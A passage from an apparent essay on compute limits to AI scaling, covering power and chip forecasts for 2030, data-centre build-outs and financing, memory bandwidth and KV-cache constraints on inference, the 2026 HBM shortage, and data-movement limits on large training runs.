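$$\frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 208, \qquad 208 \times 27\text{ MW} \approx 5.6\text{ GW}$$

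Epoch AI rounds the results to 200 times the power and 6 gigawatts (GW). Six gigawatts is just over 1% of the 477 GW that US power stations produced on average in 2023, but no single industrial site had ever used that much. The largest aluminium smelters take about 1 GW.

Epoch AI examined whether one developer could get 6 GW from a single site or from a network of sites. Companies were already discussing single campuses of 1 to 5 GW. For networks, Epoch AI estimated that US data centre capacity could grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with other uses taking 60 GW. If the largest AI company got a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 GW.

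The run would also need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had plenty of capacity for making the processors, since the H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of one of its advanced production lines. The main constraints were the supply of high-bandwidth memory and the capacity for packaging, the step in which TSMC joins the processor to its memory. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026.

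| Limit in 2030 | Supply for one training run | Largest run it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP |
| Power across a US network | 2–45 GW | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP |
| Chip manufacture | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP was likely to be feasible and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips. The main difficulty with power would be grid delays rather than cost. Even if developers had to fund every new power station themselves, that would add only about 40% to what they spend on chips in 2030. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but new plants in the US had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and a transmission line typically takes about ten years.

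### What developers built in 2025 and 2026

The power forecast has held up well so far. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, which had about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW, a little more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Including cooling, New Carlisle can draw about 1.2 GW, which is about 46 times what Llama's cluster needed and a fifth of the 6 GW in the forecast.

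Since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The sites now under construction suggest slower growth. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which would be a doubling in about 16 months. Someone could still start and finish a larger site by then, but there isn't much time left. Even at the slower pace, one site would reach 6 GW, cooling included, around the end of 2029. That extrapolation relies on only two sites, and about a fifth of Epoch AI's power estimates are probably wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

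Computing capacity has grown faster than power. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was equivalent to 80,000 H100s. That is growth of 3.3× a year, against 2.3× for power, which implies that computation per watt has grown about 1.4× a year, slightly faster than the 1.28× in the forecast.

Chip supply is also roughly on course. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 2030 training run alone would need about that many. In its 2025 report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI expected the installed total to grow 2.3× a year, which would bring it to 560 million by the end of 2029. At the time of that report, a leading training run used about 2.5% of installed capacity. The same share in 2029 would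 be 14 million, about 6 million too few. But OpenAI alone was using 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so a developer could probably make up the difference by using fewer chips for other work.

The order in which these limits will apply looks less certain. Epoch AI reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the processors themselves, held back AI chip production in 2025, much as the forecast had described. In December 2025 its researchers argued that power was less of a bottleneck in America than people thought. They had found the month before that builders could finish gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less. But Epoch AI measures those times from the start of construction, and a developer may already have waited years for permits and a grid connection. Anthropic is using several property developers at once, partly because each already controls some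 sites that have both.

Evidence of the shortage has come more from users than from researchers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30%. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor xAI, and part of Colossus 2. Serving customers and training new models use the same chips, so gaining customers can leave fewer chips for research in the short run, though it also brings in money to buy more.

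More hardware doesn't automatically lead to larger training runs. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used less computation for pre-training than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, it would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI chose to put more effort into post-training a smaller model. Someone looking only at the size of pre-training runs could have mistaken this choice for a hardware limit.

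### Longer waits for each increase

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, argued that the growth of computation would soon slow. Larger increases take longer to prepare, because a developer who has used up one source of chips has to turn to a slower one.

| What the developer must do | Total investment in computation | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
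| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to the wait. Investors can't be sure that a thousandfold increase would pay off, so they are more likely to fund a smaller one first, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. Each step then has to wait for the one before, and the delays add up. OpenAI had access to over $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025, and the amount was growing 2.2× a year. At that pace, it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With the longer waits, Edelman and Ho expect it to reach that amount around 2035.

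Edelman and Ho also list several weaknesses in their argument. Investors may learn to judge a model's value before it reaches customers. Developers can apply for permits before the money arrives, and xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, although such a project normally takes one to two years. The argument concerns a developer's whole stock of chips, so training runs could grow quickly for another year or two if they used a larger share of those chips. Edelman and Ho concede that the effect could be half as large as they estimate, but not that it will disappear.

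The evidence since then mostly goes against them. As an example of a long wait, they used Meta's Hyperion data centre, which was expected to reach more than 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026, Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.6 GW in 2028. OpenAI's growth also sped up. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. But no developer has yet had to wait for a $300 billion increase, the size at which the argument predicts the longest delays.

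### Whether the money can keep growing

A more serious reason to expect a slowdown is that spending cannot double every year forever. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on a discussion forum, estimates that the speed of the largest training systems rose about 160-fold between GPT-4's cluster in 2022 and the one planned for Abilene in 2026, or 3.55× a year. Only about 1.4× a year came from more speed per dollar, and the rest came from larger budgets. If costs kept rising at the same rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

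The 2028 figure now looks realistic. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion, so Microsoft's 2,263 MW campus could cost up to about $113 billion. According to the essay, anyone is unlikely to pay $770 billion two years later unless AI has become enormously profitable. Without larger budgets, growth would fall to 1.4× a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

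Readers objected that the essay should count chips rather than dollars, since Nvidia makes large profits on each chip and competition could force its prices down. The author replied that even selling chips at cost would shorten the 22 years by less than three, because prices can fall that far only once. Another estimate in the discussion assumes that chip production keeps growing 1.3× a year and that chips improve 1.2× a year. Computation would then grow 1.56× a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

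Epoch AI came to a similar conclusion in May 2026 by a different route. OpenAI and Anthropic had been increasing their computation faster than the world as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of the available chips. If they started with 20% of the world's computation and grew 4× a year while the total grew 3×, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow no faster than the world's supply. Keeping up 4× growth would then mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI chips and data centres every year. That spending may be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of world GDP. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop otherwise, since even a constant budget adds new and better chips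 every year.

In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months. So far, lenders have been willing to make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

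In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments are meant to repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover some of their money from the equipment, and Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the sale, has promised to cover most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and ranks last for repayment. It pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion is funding five data centres, and Google has promised to cover some of the rent if the tenant defaults.

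Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for sums of this size. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, so the loans looked sound within months. But suppliers like Broadcom and Google can guarantee only so much debt, and a trillion dollars of it would need far more revenue to support it. The Information already describes capital as the main bottleneck, in a report on a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips.

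If budgets stop growing in 2028, the delay to AGI depends on how much computation it needs. The essay projects that systems that year will be capable of runs of about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Growth of 1.4× a year from there would make Epoch AI's $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP run possible in 2032, two years late. A run of $10^{30}$ FLOP would be possible around 2037 instead of 2031 with unbroken 4× growth, and a run of $10^{32}$ FLOP around 2050 instead of 2034.

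## Moving data between memory and processor

Forecasts of computing supply are based on what chips could do if their arithmetic circuits were always busy. In practice, those circuits often sit idle until data arrive from memory, because of the memory wall that Roy warned about. This greatly slows inference, especially while a model is writing its answer, but has little effect on training.

### Why writing takes longer than reading

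A language model reads the prompt before it writes anything, a stage engineers call prefill. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, a chip can fetch a parameter from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens. In the next stage, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For a single user, the chip therefore uses each parameter it fetches on only one token. According to *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research report by Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), Alibaba's open model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill. Training resembles prefill, since the training text is also available in advance.

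The usual measure of this difference is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory:

$$I = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{bytes moved}}$$

If memory delivers $B$ bytes a second and the program does $I$ operations with each, the chip can do at most $B \times I$ operations a second. It also can't exceed its peak speed $P$. The roofline rule combines the two limits:

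$$\text{speed} = \min(P,\; B \times I)$$

On a graph of speed against intensity, this gives a slope that rises to a flat top, like a roof. The slope meets the flat part at an intensity of $P/B$, which *XQUANT* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) calls the ridge point. Faster arithmetic doesn't speed up a program below this point, and faster memory doesn't speed up a program above it.

### One user, then 281

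Nvidia's specifications for a machine with eight B200s, its chips from the generation before Rubin, list 1,440 GB of memory and 64 TB a second of memory bandwidth, or 180 GB and 8 TB a second per chip. They also list $72 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second for the whole machine, but that is for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips half the numbers because they are zeros. A footnote gives half that speed for ordinary calculations, which is $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second per chip. *NVIDIA B200*, a page from the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, has the same figures.

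Suppose the chip runs a model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each and uses all of them for every token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Memory and arithmetic then allow very different speeds:

$$\text{memory: } \frac{8 \times 10^{12}\text{ bytes/s}}{10^{11}\text{ bytes per token}} = 80 \text{ tokens/s}$$

$$\text{arithmetic: } \frac{4.5 \times 10^{15}\text{ FLOP/s}}{2 \times 10^{11}\text{ FLOP per token}} = 22{,}500 \text{ tokens/s}$$

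Generating text for a single user involves only 2 operations for each byte read from memory, while the chip needs about 562 operations per byte, its ridge point, to keep its arithmetic circuits fully busy. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the user to at most 80 tokens a second, and the arithmetic circuits work less than 0.4% of the time.

Eighty tokens a second is still more than 20 times as fast as ordinary speech, so memory bandwidth doesn't stop one copy of this model from working at a human pace. But it makes the copy expensive, because a whole chip serves one person. It can also make that person wait, because a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers needs about two minutes to write them.

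Serving many users together makes much better use of the chip. They all use the same parameters, so the chip can fetch each parameter once and apply it to everybody's next token. With $b$ users the intensity is $2b$, and it reaches the ridge point when:

$$2b = 562.5, \qquad b \approx 281$$

At that point 281 people get 80 tokens a second each, and the chip produces 22,500 a second in total while reading no more parameters than for one person. The cost per token falls almost 281-fold. This favours large providers, who have enough customers at any moment to fill the batch. Someone running the same model alone at home pays for a chip that is idle more than 99% of the time.

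An operator who wants faster answers can split the model over several chips, each of which reads only its share of the parameters. In the simplest calculation in *Inference economics of language models* (2025), the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. The range of costs is much wider in real systems, because the chips also have to exchange partial results over links with limited bandwidth.

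Many current models are harder to serve than the one in this example. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters are divided into many groups called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 leaves up to 95% of its 671 billion parameters unused for any one token. This saves arithmetic, but different users need different experts, so the chips still read nearly all the parameters for a large batch. If each parameter is used for only one token in twenty, a B200 system needs a batch of about 5,600 users, instead of 281, to reach the ridge point.

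### The key-value cache

All users share the model's parameters, but each has a separate context, which consists of the prompt and the answer so far. To write the next token, the model has to relate it to every earlier token in that context. The chip avoids recomputing everything about those tokens each time by keeping a key-value cache, which holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in every layer of the model. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this cache to a private notebook for each user, which the chip rereads in full for every new token.

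Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and a head is one of several parallel sets of keys and values. Meta's Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, so each token takes 327,680 bytes, or 0.33 MB. A context of 128,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, takes 42 GB.

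The shortest possible time per token for one user is the size of the parameters plus the cache, divided by the bandwidth, as *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) sets out. For $b$ users the same reasoning gives:

$$t = \frac{W + bK}{B}$$

$W$ is the size of the parameters and $K$ the size of one user's cache. Batching shares $W$ among more users, but each new user adds another $K$. The table applies this to the 100-billion-parameter model on one B200, assuming its cache is as large per token as Llama-3-70B's. The parameters leave 80 GB free for caches.

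| Context per user | Cache per user | Users who fit | Tokens/s for each | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.33 GB | 244 | 44 | 10,800 |
| 10,000 tokens | 3.3 GB | 24 | 45 | 1,075 |
| 128,000 tokens | 42 GB | 1 | 56 | 56 |

More memory would let a chip serve more users at once, but this raises total output only up to a point. As $b$ grows, total output approaches a limit of $B/K$, which is 190 tokens a second per chip for novel-length contexts. Eight B200s that pool their memory can hold 31 such users and produce 177 tokens a second per chip, if traffic between the chips takes no time. That is about a sixtieth of one chip's output with 1,000-token contexts.

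This matters for AGI because a system that works on a problem for days has to keep track of what it has done. Singh says reasoning models are pushing contexts from about a thousand tokens towards 100,000 or even a million. At a million tokens, the Llama cache would take 328 GB, more than the memory of a Rubin chip.

Designers have so far responded by making the cache smaller. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, kept separate keys and values for each of its 96 heads, and by the figures in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* it would need 618 GB for a 128,000-token context. Later models such as Llama-3-70B let several heads share one set. DeepSeek-V2 (2024) stores a compressed summary that the model can use to recover the keys and values, and needs only 0.07 MB per token, about a 68th of GPT-3's figure. But it handles 128,000 tokens where GPT-3 handled only about 2,000, so a full context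 takes about 9 GB in both. DeepSeek-V2's cache is also unusually compact, and contexts can keep growing after designers run out of ways to compress the cache.

If memory bandwidth were ten times higher, models would answer faster and long contexts would cost much less. Training might speed up too, because in post-training developers often have a model write many long answers and reward the good ones, and that work is mostly decode. However, ten times as many chips would give much the same total output, so low bandwidth mainly makes AGI more expensive to run.

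### Why bandwidth lags

Ma and Patterson report that the speed of Nvidia's chips in 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep growing. The increases average about 55% a year for speed and 33% for bandwidth.

Part of the cause is that arithmetic circuits fill the whole area of a chip, while on an ordinary flat design the connections to memory sit along its edges. Doubling a chip's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges. Moving data also takes a lot of energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that, for an older manufacturing process, fetching 64 bits from separate memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip itself.

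The 80-fold figure is a poor guide to what has happened since 2022, because AI doesn't use 64-bit arithmetic and Nvidia has stopped improving it. By Nvidia's specifications, which are preliminary for Rubin, Rubin is slightly slower at it than the B200. A fairer measure is the number of users needed to reach the ridge point in the earlier example. With 8-bit numbers, it is about 295 for the H100, 281 for the B200 and 398 for Rubin. With 16-bit numbers, it fell from about 295 for the H100 to 182 for Rubin, because Nvidia raised memory bandwidth more than 16-bit speed. So the gap between processor speed and memory bandwidth has kept widening lately only in the coarser formats. Operators increasingly use these formats, but the gap isn't growing as steadily as the ten-year figures suggest.

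Memory capacity has also fallen behind. Li and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's GB200 can do 34 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as the V100, although some of that increase probably comes from coarser number formats.

Price may be a harder problem to solve. Memory became much cheaper for most of the history of computing. A price list that Ma and Patterson reprint puts a gigabyte of transistor memory in 1957 at $411 billion. But from 2023 to 2025 the price of HBM rose 35%, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to make. Ordinary memory's price per gigabyte fell 46% from 2022 to 2025, but the capacity of ordinary chips is growing more slowly than it used to. Makers once took three to six years to fit four times as much data on a chip. The latest fourfold gain, which started from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten.

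### Shrinking what the chip has to read

The quickest remedies are in software. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of a whole one halves the reading time, which doubles the speed for a single user. Operators can compress the cache in the same way. Singh reports that one method, KVQuant, stores each number in 3 bits instead of 16 with hardly any loss in how well the model predicts text. In the 128,000-token example, a fourfold compression would let seven users share the B200 instead of one and raise its total output from 56 to 323 tokens a second. (The gain is more than fourfold partly because a second user only just failed to fit before.)

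Tomar and colleagues go further by using the idle arithmetic circuits. Their method stores a compressed copy of each layer's input, which takes half the space of the keys and values, and uses it to recompute them whenever the model needs them. On Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, one version cut memory use tenfold with almost no effect on predictions. On models whose heads already share keys and values, the saving was about 6.7-fold. These are research results, and they acknowledge that the extra computation may slow down today's hardware. They expect the method to become more attractive as hardware gains arithmetic capacity faster than memory.

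Another approach is to discard the parts of the context that the model is unlikely to need. Singh describes SnapKV, a method that keeps about a quarter of the cache and nearly matches the full version on average test scores. The average can mislead, because the chip can't recover a discarded token. If the answer depends on one sentence in the middle of a long contract, the model may do well until the cache becomes slightly too small and then fail completely. Quest, a safer variant, keeps everything in memory and reads only the parts that seem relevant to the current token, which saves bandwidth but not space.

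Some improvements don't affect the model's output. Older systems reserved enough memory for the longest possible answer, which wasted 60 to 80% of the cache space. Current systems allocate memory in small blocks and waste less than 4%, an approach Singh calls the default in production. When many users send the same instructions or documents, a system can also store that part of the cache only once. Operators can move idle caches to the host's ordinary memory, but reading them back takes much longer.

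The combined effect of these methods is hard to estimate. Singh complains that researchers test them with different context lengths, chips and measures of quality, so their results can barely be compared, let alone multiplied together. Compressing the cache also does almost nothing for short contexts, because the chip then spends most of its time reading parameters.

A more radical solution would be to stop generating text one token at a time. Diffusion models, which are common for images, produce a whole output at once and improve it over several steps. They need more arithmetic but avoid the repeated reading from memory. Ma and Patterson say that using this method for text could greatly simplify AI hardware, so the memory wall depends partly on how today's language models generate text.

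### Flash, stacks and processors inside memory

Ma and Patterson argue that chip designers have concentrated on the wrong things for decode, and recommend improving memory and the links between chips. (Faster links help here because a model split over many chips exchanges small, frequent messages.)

To add capacity, they propose high-bandwidth flash, which puts layers of flash memory in a stack like HBM's. One stack would hold 512 GB, over ten times as much as their HBM example, and deliver the same 1,638 GB a second. But a read takes microseconds to begin instead of nanoseconds, and repeated writing wears flash out. It therefore suits parameters, which don't change during inference, but not the cache, which grows with every token. Because its bandwidth per stack is no higher than HBM's, a model that used every parameter for every token would run no faster. The main benefit would be that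 fewer chips could hold a very large mixture-of-experts model. SanDisk first proposed the technology, and SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, later joined its development. In October 2026 SK hynix still described it as something it planned to develop, according to DonanımHaber's *Bellek bulmak daha da zorlaşabilir* (2026), a Turkish news report.

Putting processors inside the memory chips would ease the bandwidth limit, because the data would hardly have to move. Ma and Patterson say this approach, called processing-in-memory, gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. Samsung, SK hynix and the start-up UPMEM have built versions. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calls processing-in-memory, used as a supplement to GPUs, the most promising near-term response to the memory wall.

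Ma and Patterson disagree, at least for data centres. In processing-in-memory, each processor can reach only its own 32 to 64 MB of memory, so software would have to cut a 100 GB model into at least 1,500 pieces that rarely need to communicate. The manufacturing process for memory also makes slow, power-hungry processors, and the chips have little room to shed heat. Ma and Patterson prefer to put processors on separate chips close to the memory, where each could reach 16 to 32 GB and the same model would need only four to seven pieces. The gain in bandwidth per watt is smaller, at 2 to 5 times. Their objection, which rests partly on their own experience at Google, seems strong because a chip that programmers can't use efficiently doesn't save anything. They consider processing-in-memory more plausible for phones, which run smaller models for one user.

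A related idea is to stack processor and memory vertically, so that connections cover the whole area where they touch instead of just the edge. The simpler version puts arithmetic circuits in the bottom layer of an HBM stack, which leaves bandwidth the same but cuts power by a factor of two to three. Custom designs with more vertical connections could raise bandwidth too. Heat is the main difficulty, since a stack has less surface to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor slowly, which matters little in decode because decode needs little arithmetic. Marvell has a product that places processors near ordinary memory, but the stacked designs Ma and Patterson cite are mostly proposals and concepts.

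Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid external memory by filling their chips with SRAM, the fast on-chip memory. SRAM takes up so much space that language models soon became too large to fit in it, and both companies later had to add external memory.

Li and colleagues propose keeping the GPUs but replacing most of a machine's memory with a shared pool of a cheaper type. A special chip would send each GPU the next parameters just before it needed them. In their simulations, four GPUs with this pool performed about as well as eight conventional ones. Nobody has shown this on real hardware, and the design depends on the chip that runs the pool delivering data about as fast as HBM does.

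Many of these hardware remedies are still years from wide use, but cache compression and better memory management are already helping. AI will probably run on HBM for the next few years.

### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM is also hard to buy. Makers produce it in the same factories as the DRAM in phones and PCs. HBM4, the newest generation, takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM, according to the broker KB Securities (Kim, *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*). A wafer is the disc of silicon on which makers produce chips. The vertical connections in HBM take up space that could otherwise store data, and one bad chip can ruin a stack. If each of 16 chips had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, only about 85% of stacks would work.

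If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, a maker that moves 10% of its wafers from DRAM to HBM cuts its total memory output by almost 7%. AI therefore causes shortages in unrelated products. The contract price of a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the standard memory for PCs and servers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. The market research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 16.7% in 2026.

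Suppliers say the shortage will last. In October 2025, SK hynix expected HBM to stay scarce through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix: HBM Supply Shortage Expected to Continue Until 2027* (2025). A year later, the company expected demand for memory in general to exceed supply through 2030 because the latest manufacturing processes are difficult and factories take time to build, according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory modules, thinks the worst will last until mid-2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. KB Securities says available supplies could effectively run out in 2027.

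All of them profit from the belief that memory will stay scarce. SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 80%. It is also asking customers to sign contracts, usually for five years, and customers who fear a shortage until 2030 are more likely to sign. When KB Securities gave its warning, it also told investors that memory makers' shares were far too cheap. TechRadar points out that chip makers need to talk up their future profits.

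The shortage is real. Customers have paid more than five times the old price, and SK hynix has sold over half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term contracts. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that the International Energy Agency, which does not sell memory, expects HBM to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. The claim about 2030 is much weaker. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and notes that earlier memory booms all ended when new supply arrived. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk that makers will build too much.

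Investors also worry that AI spending will slow down, which is partly why SK hynix's shares remained almost 50% below their mid-year peak even after rising 10.9% following its forecast, according to Inc. Russia. UDN's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* (2026) reports that memory shares had fallen sharply shortly before the rise, when the Chinese maker CXMT announced a new memory cell design. It also reports that SK hynix has sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, which is hard to reconcile with contracts for a little over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

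How fast memory supply grows matters more to AI developers than when the shortage ends. SK hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by around 25% in 2027, according to a Korean report on its results (조, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지 지속 전망"*). At that rate, memory supply would double in about three years, while Epoch AI expects installed AI computing capacity to grow 2.3-fold each year. Developers can make up the difference for a while by outbidding phone and PC makers or by using less memory per unit of computation. After that, memory production would limit the number of AI chips even if there were enough power and processors.

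New factories could end the shortage, but they would not close the technical gap. Even with cheap memory, a B200 would need 12.5 milliseconds to read 100 GB, and a novel-length context would fill 42 GB. Ma and Patterson also expect HBM to keep getting more expensive relative to ordinary memory after the 2026 price surge ends, because taller stacks will remain difficult to build.

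## Moving data between chips and between data centres

A chip with fast memory can still sit idle while it waits for other chips. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips for one calculation, and each chip regularly needs results from the others. The benefit of a faster network depends on which links become faster and how often the chips exchange data.

### Four ways to divide the work

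In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and the software works out how to change every parameter to reduce the errors. Researchers call this set of changes the gradient. The next step starts from the changed parameters, so it can't begin until the current one has finished. Training on 20 trillion tokens in batches of 32 million takes 625,000 consecutive steps.

Within a step, engineers can split the work in four ways:

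| Split by | What each group of chips gets | When the groups exchange data |
|---|---|---|
| Data | a full copy of the model and part of the batch | once per step |
| Depth | some of the model's layers | whenever text passes from one group's layers to the next |
| Width | a slice of every layer | after every one or two multiplications of large tables |
| Expert | some of the experts in each layer | on the way to and from the experts, in each layer |

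Splitting by data is the simplest. The groups average their gradients at the end of each step, which requires each group to receive about two numbers per parameter, one while the groups add up the gradients and one when the result comes back. For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per number, each group receives about 2 TB per step.

Layers are the stages through which a model processes text in order, so splitting by depth works like an assembly line. The groups exchange little data, but most of the line stands still if there is only one item on it. With $p$ groups and a batch cut into $m$ pieces, each group is idle for this share of the time:

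$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+m}$$

If eight groups of chips pass the whole batch along at once, each group is idle 87.5% of the time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces this to 18%, and newer schedules can fill the remaining idle time with calculations whose order doesn't matter.

Splitting by width needs the most frequent exchanges, so engineers currently do it only over the fastest links. Large training runs combine several methods. The developers of Falcon-180B, a 2023 language model, used 4,096 GPUs by splitting the data 64 ways, the depth 8 ways and the width 8 ways. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that combining methods helps because the traffic from each method grows with the number of ways it splits the work, while the number of chips is the product of those numbers.

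However engineers divide the work, using more chips means splitting it into smaller pieces, which need more data movement per operation. Multiplying two tables with $d$ rows and $d$ columns takes about $2d^3$ operations and requires moving about $3d^2$ numbers to and from memory. If $d$ halves, the arithmetic falls eightfold, but the data moved falls only fourfold. If a developer keeps adding chips to the same run, the chips will eventually spend most of their time moving data.

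### How large a run can get in three months

In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated where this point lies. They wrote a simulator that tries every way of dividing a training run over a given number of chips and picks the fastest. They allowed three months for the run, because developers rarely train for longer than six in case their chips and methods go out of date. They measured success by utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that does useful work.

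For Nvidia's H100s in groups of eight, utilization starts to fall in training runs of about $10^{28}$ FLOP, 20 times the estimate for Grok 4. (The best guess for this threshold is $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP.) Specialized links that give many more chips high-bandwidth connections would keep utilization high up to about $10^{30}$ FLOP. Near $10^{31}$ FLOP, latency prevents training runs from growing any larger.

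Between $10^{28}$ and $10^{31}$ FLOP, training gets more expensive but remains possible. Where bandwidth is the limit, a developer who buys ten times as many chips still gets about five times as much computing done, but once training reaches the latency limit, extra chips don't speed it up.

These figures are for ordinary "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. They are optimistic in that the simulated chips never fail. They are based on the links available in 2024, though newer chips don't necessarily do better. In the simulations, the H100 became inefficient at a smaller scale than its predecessor, the A100, because Nvidia had increased arithmetic speed more than memory and network bandwidth.

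Epoch AI forecast a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP for 2030, ten times the best guess for the efficient limit. If Erdil and Schneider-Joseph are right, developers will need better links or different training methods before then, or will have to accept that many of their chips are idle.

### Where the latency limit comes from

The latency limit follows from counting the operations that have to happen in order. The calculation uses these quantities:

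- $N$ is the number of parameters, and $L$ is the number of layers.
- $b$ is the batch size in tokens.
- $t_{\text{train}}$ is the time allowed for training.
- $t_L$ is the shortest time in which a chip can do one multiplication of two tables and pass on the result, however small the tables are.

A common rule for getting the most out of a training budget is to train on 20 tokens per parameter (the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model). The run therefore takes $20N/b$ steps.

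To keep the chips busy, the developer gives each layer to its own group of chips and cuts the batch into $2L$ pieces. In the simplified model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, each piece needs six multiplications in each layer: two while the model makes its predictions and four while the software works out the gradient. Each takes at least $t_L$, so a step takes at least $2L \times 6 \times t_L = 12Lt_L$. All the steps have to fit into the time allowed:

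$$\frac{20N}{b} \times 12\,L\,t_L \le t_{\text{train}} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad N \le \frac{1}{240}\cdot\frac{b}{L}\cdot\frac{t_{\text{train}}}{t_L}$$

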